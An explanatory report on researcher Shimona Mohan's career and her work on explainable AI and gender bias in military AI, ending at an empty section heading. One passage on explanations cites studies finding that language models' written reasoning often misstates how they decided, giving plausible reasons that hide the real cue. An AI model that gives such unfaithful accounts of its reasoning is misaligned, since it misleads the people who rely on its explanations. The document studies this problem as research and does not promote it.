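# The career and research of Shimona Mohan on military AI, gender and disarmament

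## Education, posts and current role

Shimona Mohan is a researcher from India who works on artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and gender in international security. She is employed by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva, an autonomous institute within the UN that studies disarmament and security and is funded by voluntary contributions. Its authors publish under their own names and do not speak for the UN or for the governments that fund the work.

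According to her staff profile (UNIDIR, *Shimona Mohan*), Mohan is a Researcher in UNIDIR's Integrated Approaches Programme and in its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which is part of the Security and Technology Programme. UNIDIR announced the centre on 17 June 2026 to bring together all its work on AI and security (UNIDIR, *A new home for AI governance*, 2026).

Much of Mohan's work concerns military AI, meaning any use of AI by armed forces, not just in weapons. *Military AI and Autonomous Weapons* (Bhatt and Mohan, 2025), a podcast episode from the think tank Carnegie India, also covers decision support, logistics, disinformation campaigns and border security.

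Mohan has presented her research to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the part of military AI that has its own diplomatic forum. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes autonomous weapons as weapons that can select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. States have never agreed on a legal definition. They discuss LAWS under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The talks began in 2014 as informal yearly meetings and became a formal GGE in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the research arm of the US Congress. States adopt the group's reports by consensus, so a single objection can hold up a text. The group did not reach a provisional agreement on how to characterise the weapons until November 2024.

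### Delhi and Geneva

Mohan holds a bachelor's degree with honours in political science from Miranda House, a college of the University of Delhi, and a master's in International Affairs from the Geneva Graduate Institute. *Shimona Mohan*, a biography on the site of the UN youth initiative Youth4Disarmament, lists both degrees without dates. She probably finished the master's in 2021, because the author note in Dalaqua, Mohan and Salama's *Gender Perspectives on Arms Control and Disarmament*, which UNIDIR published in December 2021, describes it as recent.

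By then she had spent time at India's Ministry of External Affairs and at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. Youth4Disarmament calls both positions internships, while the UNIDIR note says only that she "worked" at both. Neither source gives dates.

Mohan's first job at UNIDIR was as a Graduate Professional in the Gender and Disarmament Programme, which Renata Hessmann Dalaqua led. Graduate Professionals support research and programme activities, according to UNIDIR's vacancy notice *Graduate Professional (Integrated Approaches)* (2026). The notice also lists Gender and Disarmament under Integrated Approaches, so Mohan seems to work today in a later form of the programme where she started. She held the junior post in December 2021 and had left it by the time Youth4Disarmament wrote up her September 2022 workshop. She later returned to UNIDIR from New Delhi.

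### Two reports from 2021

As a student, before or during that job, Mohan wrote *Lethal autonomous weapons systems and existing legal frameworks* with Bram Goede, Abby Naumann and Shubhangi Priya. It was a 47-page Applied Research Project with Claudia Seymour as faculty lead. The Graduate Institute's catalogue dates it 2020, while Youth4Disarmament dates it August 2021. The catalogue may be using the academic year in which the project began, but the entry doesn't confirm this.

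The partner was the institute's International Law Department, which hosted a larger project on LAWS and war crimes. Paola Gaeta, a professor of international law, led that project from July 2018 to June 2022 with funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation. It dealt with a gap in criminal responsibility. To convict someone of a war crime, a court must normally find criminal intent and a causal link between the person's conduct and the harm. If a soldier activates a weapon that then picks an unlawful target by itself, the soldier may have intended no crime, and the link between the activation and the resulting death may be too weak. The Geneva Graduate Institute considers both problems likely, and the project looked for remedies in international and domestic law.

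The student report fits the domestic half of that inquiry. Going by its subtitle, it drew on an analysis of selected national regulations and interviews with experts. The catalogue entry names neither the countries nor the interviewees, and it has no abstract, so the report's conclusions are not easy to find. The report does show that Mohan was working on the law of autonomous weapons before she wrote about AI for a think tank or for the UN.

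Mohan wrote the other, much better documented report of that year with Dalaqua and Hana Salama, a UNIDIR researcher who had earlier worked on small arms and on recording casualties. It summarises an online workshop that UNIDIR ran between 21 and 29 September 2021, with four days of discussion. The 52 participants came from 11 countries in South and South-East Asia and from three organisations: UN Women, the UN's regional disarmament centre and the inter-parliamentary assembly of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. They included diplomats, military officers, activists and academics.

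Much of the discussion was about violence against women, both online and offline. Dalaqua and colleagues cite UN Women data from India, Malaysia and Sri Lanka showing that misogynistic posts and engagement with them rose by 168 per cent during the lockdowns of March to June 2020, compared with the same months of 2019. The report gives this one figure for volume and engagement together, which makes it hard to interpret. Participants complained that victims had little recourse because misogyny was not a separate category for reporting offensive content, and the police and courts responded slowly.

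The workshop participants thought arms control treaties were helpful but insufficient. The Arms Trade Treaty requires exporting states to consider whether their weapons might be used to commit serious gender-based violence, but Asia had fewer members of the treaty than any other region. Some of the violence also involves nothing that a treaty would class as a weapon, and participants gave acid attacks as an example.

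They saw more promise in the Women, Peace and Security (WPS) agenda, a body of policy that grew out of UN Security Council Resolution 1325 of 2000. Governments carry it out through national action plans. The Philippines had included small-arms control in its plan. Nepal had not, but civil society groups and politicians there were pressing for it as the country prepared its second plan. To support such measures, the report also cites research from more than ten countries linking stricter rules on buying firearms to fewer killings by intimate partners, though it acknowledges that this link is a correlation.

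The remaining findings concern who works in security. Women made up between 6 and 20 per cent of police officers in the ASEAN region, and one participant remarked that people treat gender as a distraction from "hard security", a phrase that helps to keep women out of the discussion. As examples of change, the report cites a publicity campaign by Singapore's police that showed women in a wide range of divisions, and the training of women as deminers in Thailand. It concludes that gender equality is achievable and good for security, relying on World Bank research that more equal states are also more peaceful. This is the weakest step in the argument, because peace may make equality easier, or wealth may help both, and the report does not try to separate these explanations.

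The document is limited as evidence because it reports what people at one workshop thought, leaves most remarks unattributed, and takes its figures from other organisations' studies. The discussion does not cover AI, and autonomous weapons and cyberspace appear only in the author note, as Mohan's interests.

### The 2022 workshop and the move to New Delhi

She brought those interests together on 30 September 2022, in an online workshop called "Gender, Disarmament and Emerging Technologies". In its three sessions, Dalaqua spoke on gender and disarmament; Charlie Ovink, a political affairs officer at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, on disarmament and emerging technologies; and Allison Gardner, a co-founder of the group Women Leading in AI, on emerging technologies and gender. Students, researchers and people from government, industry and civil society attended. Youth4Disarmament doesn't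 say how many people took part, and the only conclusion it reports is that such discussions should happen again.

By then Mohan was publishing with the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. She worked in its Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology, which covers cybersecurity, nuclear safety, space governance and technology policy. The earliest dated evidence of her work there is *Managing Expectations*, an August 2022 brief on explainable AI in the military. A second brief, on gender bias, followed in 2023. The contributor list on the ORF author page of a colleague, Shravishtha Ajaykumar, shows 24 contributions by Mohan in total.

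Sources give two titles for her at ORF. She is listed as a Junior Fellow in the note under the 2022 brief and in *Hypersexualising Women, Men Depicted As Warriors*, an Outlook interview on AI and gender stereotypes. The interview appeared no earlier than 18 May 2023, the date of the photograph above it. Elsewhere on its site, ORF calls her a Research Assistant. A promotion from assistant to fellow would explain the difference, but ORF dates neither title.

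UNIDIR's profile names two more employers from the years before her return: the secretariat of Think20, the network of think tanks that advises the G20, during India's presidency, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. India held the presidency from December 2022 to November 2023, so her Think20 work must have overlapped with her time at ORF or directly followed it. The record doesn't include her title at Carnegie, the year or which office she worked for. Youth4Disarmament's biography omits Carnegie, but this is weak evidence that she worked there after 2022, because the biography also omits ORF as an employer and lists it only as a publisher. She appeared on the Carnegie India podcast in August 2025 as a guest from UNIDIR.

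### The 2024 award

Biographies of Mohan from UNIDIR and Carnegie India both state that she was one of the "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics" for 2024. The list comes from Women in AI Ethics, a US non-profit project that Mia Shah-Dand began in 2018 with the first such list. Women in AI Ethics' *5 Year Impact Report* (2024) announces the 2024 edition but does not print the hundred names, so it does not confirm that Mohan was included. There is no particular reason to doubt the biographies, but they are weaker evidence than the list itself, and both may well be based on the same text by Mohan.

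Women in AI Ethics, which gives the award, encourages people to nominate themselves, charges no fee and asks for no references. For 2024, a committee of five reviewed 600 entries from the project's directory. The committee tries not to pick anyone twice and ignores fame and follower counts, because the purpose is to bring forward experts whom conference organisers and employers overlook. Nearly 40 per cent of the people listed that year came from non-Western countries. The organisation concedes that its lists are open to self-selection bias. Being listed is a sign that the committee valued a person's work, but it is little evidence of how much influence that work has had.

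The list was out by 21 December 2023, when the Responsible AI Institute (2023) congratulated one of its staff on being included. Most of whatever the committee read of Mohan's work must therefore date from her years at ORF and her first spell at UNIDIR.

### Back at UNIDIR

Mohan rejoined UNIDIR between August 2023 and March 2024, though no public announcement gives the exact month. She returned as an Associate Researcher, a step above her old post. She now worked for the gender programme and also for Security and Technology, which covers cyber operations, AI, LAWS and uncrewed systems.

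She still had that title on 28 August 2025, when Carnegie India released the podcast. She has since become a Researcher, although the staff list on UNIDIR's *Security and Technology* programme page still shows her old rank. An earlier version of her UNIDIR profile, *Shimona Mohan*, gives the new rank but does not mention the Centre of Excellence. If UNIDIR updated the profile promptly when the centre opened, she was promoted between the end of August 2025 and the middle of June 2026.

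## Her study of explainable AI in the military

In *Managing Expectations*, her August 2022 brief for ORF, Mohan asks whether explainable AI (XAI) can do what armed forces hope it will. XAI methods are meant to let people understand why an AI system produced an output. She thinks militaries should develop XAI, but she sees "a lot of idealism" around it and treats it as one more tool with strengths and weaknesses.

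The brief is a scoping study, so Mohan surveyed the subject without running tests of her own. She used published documents and interviews with people who had experience in government, defence services, civil society or universities. The endnotes cite June 2022 interviews with unnamed experts at four organisations: the Center for a New American Security, the Responsible AI Institute, the AI Asia Pacific Institute and the University of Pretoria. None of these is an armed force or a defence ministry, which is a weakness in a paper about what soldiers need to understand.

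### The black box problem

An AI system is a black box when its users cannot see how it gets from input to output. Mohan's example is a classifier that recognised pictures of horses by the watermarks and copyright tags they shared rather than by the horses themselves. She compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it.

Someone who saw only the classifier's answers would not notice the problem, because the answers were right. A target-recognition system with the same defect could do well in trials and then fail in the field, where the accidental clue is missing. Mohan is concerned that many such faults come to light only in the output, when the damage may be irreversible. Her later work on gender reuses the brief's figures on bias in 133 AI systems and its example of a weapon that misidentifies a woman.

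### Simple models and second models

Mohan divides XAI methods into ante-hoc and post-hoc. An ante-hoc method uses a model simple enough to follow, such as a short list of if-then rules that a user can read to check a decision by hand. A post-hoc method leaves the black-box model unchanged and adds a second model to explain its outputs. Some post-hoc methods work on any black box because they need only its inputs and outputs, while others work only on certain types of model.

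Much of this research grew out of a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Mohan dates it to 2016, when DARPA called for proposals, but Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the work began in May 2017. Eleven teams built systems for intelligence analysts deciding which of a program's alerts to pursue, and for operators deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation.

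DARPA wanted to measure explanations by whether they helped people. It planned for each team to compare users who had full, partial or no explanations, and to include an ordinary system without explanations as a baseline. The teams would measure how satisfied users were, how well they understood the system, how well they did the task and whether they trusted the system when they should.

### Does explainability cost performance?

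Mohan calls the trade-off between performance and explainability a "cardinal problem" of XAI. In her account, ante-hoc models are easy to explain because they are simple, but that simplicity also makes them perform poorly, and the systems that perform best are the hardest to understand. She doubts that politicians will keep funding XAI if it makes systems worse.

She adds that a high-performing system is not necessarily more accurate or less biased than a low-performing one. This is confusing, because Gunning and Aha give predictive accuracy as their example of performance and the brief offers no other definition. She may mean that a high test score does not guarantee good decisions in use, as the horse pictures show.

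Mohan cites no evidence for the trade-off itself. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to a DARPA graph that shows explainability falling as performance rises. The graph was not based on data, and its axes had no units. Gunning and Aha describe their version as "notional".

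Rudin gives counterexamples. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well. When Rudin's team tried to predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the model helped the team find mistakes in the data, which improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

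Other comparisons have found that interpretable models perform slightly worse. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were slightly more accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model scored 0.917 and an interpretable model 0.900 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

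For armed forces, whether a simple model can match a complex one depends heavily on the kind of data. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains that when outcomes are noisy, many different models perform about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Complex neural networks dominate object recognition, where outcomes are less noisy because a picture of a chair always contains a chair. So a simple model may be good enough to forecast which vehicles will break down, while a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is more plausible for a drone that picks out targets by camera. Rudin's earlier paper holds, however, that designers can build some interpretability into vision systems without losing accuracy.

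In one case from DARPA's programme, explanation even improved performance. Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides, that a technique developed for explaining image classifiers raised accuracy on a set of aircraft pictures from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent. The technique checks whether the evidence behind a decision resembles the evidence the classifier used in training.

### Do explanations help the person reading them?

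Mohan also cites a DARPA finding that the mental effort of interpreting explanations can make users perform worse, and concludes that an explanation is useless to someone without the training to understand it.

The same finding appears in Turek's slides, which draw on user studies with 12,700 participants. The slides also list more encouraging results that Mohan leaves out. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, and explanations could improve their work if the task was hard enough. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, which is when a soldier would need them most. The slides don't include the size of any of these effects.

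Recent experiments give more reason for doubt than Mohan had in 2022. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a study led from the US Army's research laboratory, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict someone's income bracket or whether a student would pass. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation written at one of three levels of persuasiveness. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but did not make them measurably more accurate.

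Later evidence also weakens DARPA's finding about wrong predictions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people given a wrong prediction were right 33.67 per cent of the time both before and after reading the explanation. The estimate is imprecise, so a modest benefit is still possible.

Explanations may also draw attention away from what people are supposed to judge. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking and found that users looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. They valued the explanations, but did not become more confident or accept more of the advice. A commander would have the same problem if they read the system's reasons and not the map.

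There are exceptions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive texts, but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations gave people hardly any useful new information.

It may work better to collect the human's and the AI's judgements separately and then combine them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this method with giving people AI advice and an explanation, using 50,390 decisions made with explanations. The independent method was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. Among expert dermatologists, explanations added nothing to plain AI advice, while the independent method raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. None of these tasks was military, and soldiers would usually have less time to decide.

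### Are the explanations true?

An explanation can also be false. Rudin points out that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the black box perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and the user cannot tell which ones. Even a correct explanation may give the user little information. Rudin shows two nearly identical heat maps of the image regions that a classifier used, one as evidence that a picture shows a husky and the other as evidence that it shows a flute.

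Mohan wrote before language models that write out their reasoning were widely used. These models fit neither of her categories well, because the same model gives the answer and the explanation. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), the written reasoning often does not match how the model decided. In one experiment, when researchers reordered the options in a multiple-choice question, models changed their answers and then gave logical-sounding reasons that did not mention the order.

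Some researchers think this evidence proves less than it seems to. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning which leaves out a cue may be incomplete rather than false, since any short explanation omits something. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. These points are useful to engineers, but whether an explanation is incomplete or false matters less to a weapon's operator. An explanation of the horse classifier that mentioned hooves but left out the watermark would mislead its reader in either case.

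Mohan anticipated part of this. She asks whether an AI system labels a picture a horse because of the tail, the hooves or the background, and notes that one explanation can hide others. She therefore doubts that even a technical breakthrough would close every gap.

### Should weapons use only explainable AI?

Early in DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) programme, Salmanowitz (2018) made an optimistic legal case for the technology in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Salmanowitz argued that explanations would let testers see which cues a weapon used to tell civilians from combatants. Investigators could trace responsibility to whoever chose to delegate a task to the weapon, and designers might even program a weapon to fire only if its explanation met certain criteria. Salmanowitz made all this conditional on XAI research succeeding. The last idea would be dangerous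 if the explanations didn't match what the system was doing.

The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both include explainability among the factors that matter for autonomous weapons. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, thinks they expect too much of it. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on radar signals. If a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody can read an explanation during the attack. If a person is supervising, a short explanation may omit something important, and a long one takes too long to read.

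Wood accepts that explanations help the engineers who design or repair a system. For soldiers, he thinks long training with one particular system matters more, and he compares this to the way a handler knows a combat dog, unable to see into its mind but able to predict what it will do. Wood also fears that explainability will become a "check box" that lets armies deploy a weapon without people who know it well.

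Wood's argument about operators fits the recent experiments, but his comparison with a dog is imperfect because a software update can change how every copy of a weapon behaves overnight, and an operator's experience may then be out of date. He also says less about lawyers and investigators, who need to establish why a weapon acted as it did and have more time than an operator to read an explanation.

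### Her proposals and what has happened since

Mohan's first proposal is to design explanations around who needs to know what. Developers would list the explanations that users require, build the system to produce them and use feedback to improve them. This is her most convincing idea, and *Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests a way to carry it out, which is to test people without explanations first and then select explanations that supply what they are missing.

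She also wants military standards and certification, so that checks for explainability, reliability and bias don't depend on political will in each case. One civilian scheme she offers as a model is the Responsible AI Institute's certificate, which she says involves a "robust process". Her source is the expert she interviewed at the institute, so this isn't independent evidence that the certificate works.

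Mohan also calls for independent oversight, because companies and military contractors may write standards that suit themselves. She does not say which body would provide it or how that body would get access to secret weapons. This is a serious gap, since she notes that several states resist even standardised legal reviews of autonomous weapons.

The brief's list of national projects shows how early the field was in 2022. Sweden's defence research agency had begun a study in 2020 on helping users understand AI systems and developers find faults. The Indian Navy had called for papers for a webinar. The Pentagon was seeking explainable decision aids for wargames, and Britain had just made "understanding" one of its principles for AI in defence. Mohan also reports an Indian plan for 25 defence AI products by 2024, but the endnote cites an article about Israel's AI strategy, probably by mistake.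 She found no country that was publicly measuring its progress on XAI.

The United States has since kept explainability in its policy while expanding its use of autonomous weapons. Wood cites a 2023 Defense Department document that names explainability as a factor. Wood also reports that the United States planned that year to begin using thousands of new autonomous systems within two years.

The brief describes Israel as working to put AI into all its military systems. Israel later used AI in Gaza to generate targets and support decisions. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, notes that Israel has disclosed little about how these systems work.

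## Her argument about gender bias in military AI

Mohan's second main study for ORF, *Filling the Blanks*, came out in August 2023, a year after the brief on explainable AI. Mohan (2023) argues that armed forces develop AI in a "gender vacuum", and that this puts civilians of every gender at risk.

Mohan starts with the people who build and use the technology. About 92 per cent of software professionals are men, and women make up between 0.3 and 20 per cent of the armed forces in most countries. She thinks systems from such male-dominated settings are quite likely to be biased. She adds that officials see gender as a "soft" issue and often include it only as a formality. These are good reasons to look for bias, but they don't show that any particular system is biased.

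### How bias gets into a weapon

An AI system learns from examples, so if its dataset contains few women, it will tend to make more mistakes about them. Mohan thinks such gaps are common because governments rarely prioritise data about women. She cites a UN Women estimate that only 13 per cent of countries have a dedicated budget for gender statistics.

A balanced dataset can still produce a biased system. If the people who label the training examples keep labelling nurses as women and doctors as men, the system learns the stereotype. The algorithm may then strengthen the pattern in ways that nobody can trace. Developers can see the problem only in the outputs, and they may miss it there if they share the stereotype.

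Mohan writes that civilian tools such as facial recognition can pass "seamlessly" into conflict. A tool that works poorly for some people in civilian life could then also fail them in war, where a mistake may be fatal. Elsewhere the brief cites a Reuters report from March 2022 that Ukraine had started using facial recognition from Clearview AI.

### Two opposite mistakes

Mohan gives two examples of the harm. In the first, an armed force assumes that men are fighters and deliberately uses facial recognition to pick out men and boys, and so targets civilian men. In the second, the bias is accidental. A system that is bad at recognising women mistakes a civilian woman for a non-human object and treats her as one.

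*Does Military AI Have Gender?* (Chandler, 2021) had already described the danger to civilian men. Katherine Chandler, a professor at Georgetown University, wrote the report for UNIDIR and thanks Mohan for her comments on it. She considers a system trained on records of the war in Afghanistan, where soldiers judged who was an acceptable target partly by gender and age. The system would probably learn that men of military age are targets and that women and children are not, which would turn the soldiers' judgement in one war into a fixed rule. Deleting gender from the data might not help, because clothing or weapons can stand in for it.

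More complete data would not solve this either, since the records would accurately show how soldiers chose their targets. Blanchard and Bruun (2024) make a similar point about surveillance in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI background paper. If armed forces have watched one group more closely than others, that group will stand out even in a correct record of past targets.

Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, cites *+972 Magazine*'s reporting on Lavender, a system that Israel used in the war in Gaza to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. One of the magazine's sources said that the human check on a target took about 20 seconds and amounted to making sure that the target was male. If the account is accurate, it supports Mohan's worry about civilian men. But the bias it describes was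 in the human check, and it does not show how the software itself treated men and women.

The example of a woman mistaken for an object does not appear in Chandler's report, and Mohan develops it less fully. She doesn't explain why a weapon would attack something it had classified as an object. A weapon built to destroy vehicles might attack a woman if it mistook her for one, but that would be an odd mistake.

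SIPRI describes a more likely route to harm in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025). Armed forces may use AI to estimate how many civilians are near a target. If the software misses some of them, the commander will underestimate the deaths and may approve an attack that the law forbids as disproportionate. SIPRI's example is a system that has never been shown people in wheelchairs. Women could be harmed in the same way, without being targeted, if a system detected them poorly.

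SIPRI also distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies someone can kill them directly, while a faulty recommendation does harm only if a person acts on it. SIPRI defines bias more narrowly than Mohan does, including only unintentional bias, so its definition would not cover an army that deliberately targeted men.

### The interview and the factsheet

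Around the time of the brief, or a few months earlier, Mohan applied the same reasoning to consumer products in her interview with Outlook. She said that Lensa, an avatar app, sexualised its pictures of women and portrayed men as warriors and astronauts. The magazine also took an example from her research, a GPT-4 story about a boy and a girl choosing what to study at university. The boy liked science and technology, and the girl was considering fine art. This single example doesn't show how often the model produces such stereotypes.

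Her most serious consumer example was Apple's credit card, whose algorithm she said gave men more credit than women with similar or better credit histories. The brief repeats this as an established fact, but the source in its endnotes is a news report about an investigation into complaints, which is weaker evidence than she implies.

Mohan also told Outlook that in supervised learning a developer oversees the system and can correct it. In standard usage, "supervised" means only that the training examples are labeled, which does not guarantee that anyone is watching for bias. Her explanation in the brief is closer to this standard usage.

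Mohan and Dongyoun Cho condensed the argument into a UNIDIR factsheet, *Gender and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). They trace bias to the data, the models and the people involved, and repeat the examples of the civilian man and the woman taken for an object. They no longer say that one mistake is deliberate and the other accidental.

They also argue that armed forces have their own reason to care about bias, because it makes a system less effective. SIPRI gives the example of a weapon trained only on images of male fighters, which may overlook female ones.

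### What the numbers measure

Both the brief and the factsheet use a finding that 44 per cent of 133 AI systems showed gender bias and 26 per cent showed both gender and racial bias. The finding comes from *When Good Algorithms Go Sexist* (Smith and Rustagi, 2021), an article in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*. Mohan's brief calls it a Stanford study, but Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi did the work at a centre of Berkeley's Haas business school.

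Smith and Rustagi collected around 133 publicly available cases of bias in AI from 1988 to 2021. Of these systems, 59 (44 per cent) showed gender bias, and 34 of the 59 also showed racial bias. Because the sample included only systems known to be biased, the 44 per cent does not measure how common gender bias is in AI in general.

Chandler correctly describes the 133 systems as biased, and so does Mohan's own brief. Mohan and Cho omit the word and write of "133 AI systems employed across sectors", so a reader would conclude that nearly half of all AI has a gender bias. Others have made the same mistake, including EVE Programme in the title *44% of AIs contain gender bias*.

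Smith and Rustagi also report that women hold 22 per cent of jobs in AI and data science, a figure more relevant to Mohan's argument than the 8 per cent she gives for software as a whole.

Mohan's other main statistic comes from Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs that classify people as male or female from photographs of their faces. The error rate was 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men and reached 34.7 per cent for dark-skinned women, as MIT News reported in *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*.

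The 34.7 per cent figure measures how often the software labelled darker-skinned women as men. Mohan writes that most programs fail to "recognise" darker female faces up to 34 per cent of the time, and Mohan and Cho write that popular tools "do not detect" certain faces. Recognising a face usually means matching it to a known person, and detecting one means finding it in a picture, so the figure does not measure either task.

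The study does not support her example of a system that mistakes a woman for an object. It fits better with her worry about systems that treat men as fighters, because such a system would also endanger a woman it had labelled a man.

Later software has been more accurate. Chandler cites a 2021 evaluation of commercial programs with lower error rates, although all of them still favoured men and tended to make more mistakes about dark-skinned women. In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024), every model's gender labels matched those of human annotators more than 94 per cent of the time. However, these were general models that answer questions about images, and most of the images showed gender clearly. An overall score can also hide poor results for one group. Even so, the Gender Shades figure is too old to describe software that an armed force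 would buy today.

### From civilian software to weapons

The evidence is thinnest where Mohan's argument moves from civilian products to weapons. Mohan and Cho acknowledge that there is less research on military AI, as Chandler had in 2021. Blanchard and Bruun still called the humanitarian consequences "relatively underexplored" at the end of 2024. For its 2025 report, SIPRI reviewed the literature, interviewed five experts and held a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. None of these works compares a real military system's error rates for men and women.

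Some facts support the inference. Chandler quotes Nand Mulchandani, then chief technology officer of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who said in 2020 that the data behind current AI systems did not represent the world's terrain or faces. SIPRI adds that private companies build and train the general models that underlie many military systems, so a military system could inherit a commercial model's faults.

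But a civilian error rate does not carry over to a weapon. Chandler reports that accuracy at identifying objects fell from 97 per cent on a standard set of images to between 50 and 55 per cent on photographs of objects at odd angles or in cluttered rooms. A weapon may likewise be less accurate in war than in civilian tests, but that would not show whether it would identify women less accurately than men. A drone that looks for people from above may not see faces at all, so a gender gap in accuracy on faces could disappear, and a new one could appear for bodies or clothing.

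Evidence from civilian AI applies less directly to military AI than Mohan suggests. The civilian cases show that companies can sell software that works far better for some people than for others. This is enough to justify testing military systems for differences in performance by gender, but not to predict the results.

### Her technical remedies

Mohan wants developers to use datasets that represent the population fairly, and everyone who labels data or builds, tests or operates a system to have training on gender. Developers would then audit the system for bias and use explainable AI to look for the cause, although a year earlier she had warned against idealism about that technology. "Gendered threat modelling" would be a last check for dangers to particular genders that the developers had missed.

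Better data would be hard to get. Mohan cites a suggestion from Data2X, a group at the United Nations Foundation, to use data from people's devices and online activity. But Smith and Rustagi note that about 300 million fewer women than men use the internet on a mobile phone, so this data would also underrepresent women.

Bruun and Bo (2025) point out in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* that collecting data on people in a war zone also means watching them more closely. Chandler sees a contradiction here for weapons in particular, because the system may kill the same people it must represent accurately.

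The audit is the most practical of these proposals because testers can count a black-box system's mistakes without seeing inside it. Buolamwini and Gebru found large gaps in error rates by comparing outputs with the right answers. Chandler goes further than Mohan and asks for independent auditors, who would use test scenarios separate from the training data. For some systems that identify people, she wants an international committee of experts to evaluate them.

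### Gender-sensitive weapons reviews

A weapons review is a state's check on whether a new weapon would break international law. Mohan writes that every country must carry out such reviews, but the explicit duty in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions binds only states party to the protocol. Few countries are known to conduct reviews. Those that do assign them to their own armed forces or defence research agencies, and Mohan objects that no outside body checks the results.

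She takes up a proposal from Farrés Jiménez's *Gendering the Legal Review of New Means and Methods of Warfare* (2022). Reviewers would carry out the usual legal review and then break down the results by gender, with help from gender advisers. For a targeting system, they could compare how often it mistook civilian men and civilian women for fighters, and how often it failed to detect each group. Mohan and Cho also recommend gender reviews as part of the regular national review process.

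It is less clear what a state would have to do if its reviewers found a difference. The law of armed conflict forbids discrimination against people in an enemy's power, such as prisoners, but SIPRI says it is unsettled whether the same rule covers the choice of targets. Armed forces must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and SIPRI argues that they could break this rule through negligence. A gender review would have more force if states accepted that ignoring a foreseeable bias counts as negligence.

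A single review before a weapon enters service may also not be enough, because data that represents a population well at the start of a war may be out of date a year later. SIPRI notes that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict.

In her broader policy proposals, Mohan wants gender to stay on the agenda of the talks on autonomous weapons and suggests that countries add military AI to their feminist foreign policies and their national plans on Women, Peace and Security. Mohan and Cho also ask for more women diplomats, funding for research and more exchange between countries. Neither publication offers evidence that such measures change how a weapon performs. The case for diverse teams of developers is somewhat stronger, since Smith and Rustagi cite a study in which diverse groups were better at reducing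 algorithmic bias.

### Would an unbiased weapon be acceptable?

In her brief, Mohan expects military AI to become more common and asks how to make it less harmful. She does not call for a ban. Ray Acheson, who directs the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, rejects that starting point. At a UN side event in October 2025, Acheson asked why armed forces should use AI at all, when the benefits are only asserted and the harm is well known from other sectors. Acheson also warned that a state could program a weapon to target a group on purpose. Better data would not prevent that, and might make the weapon more efficient at it.

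Chandler's partial reply is that a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover many other military uses of AI, such as recruitment software that passes over women or relief systems that do not provide for them. She does not see reducing bias as an alternative to prohibition, and thinks states should suspend or ban systems that could make gender-based harm worse. This answers people who want to ban only the weapons, but not Acheson, who wants to keep AI out of military systems altogether. The best answer to Acheson is that armed forces already use AI, and civilians need protection from its mistakes in the meantime.

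Bias can also be a reason to restrict weapons. SIPRI concludes that no one can remove it entirely, and most of the experts it consulted wanted to keep AI-enabled autonomous weapons out of populated areas and to rule out their use against people. Bruun and Bo give an attack on clearly identifiable military objects in a place without civilians as an example of a use with a low risk of harm from bias. Mohan's argument supports such limits at least as well as it supports her own remedies, because the limits would protect both the civilian man and the woman the system failed to detect, even if nobody found the fault in the software.

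## Her work in UN negotiations and training for diplomats

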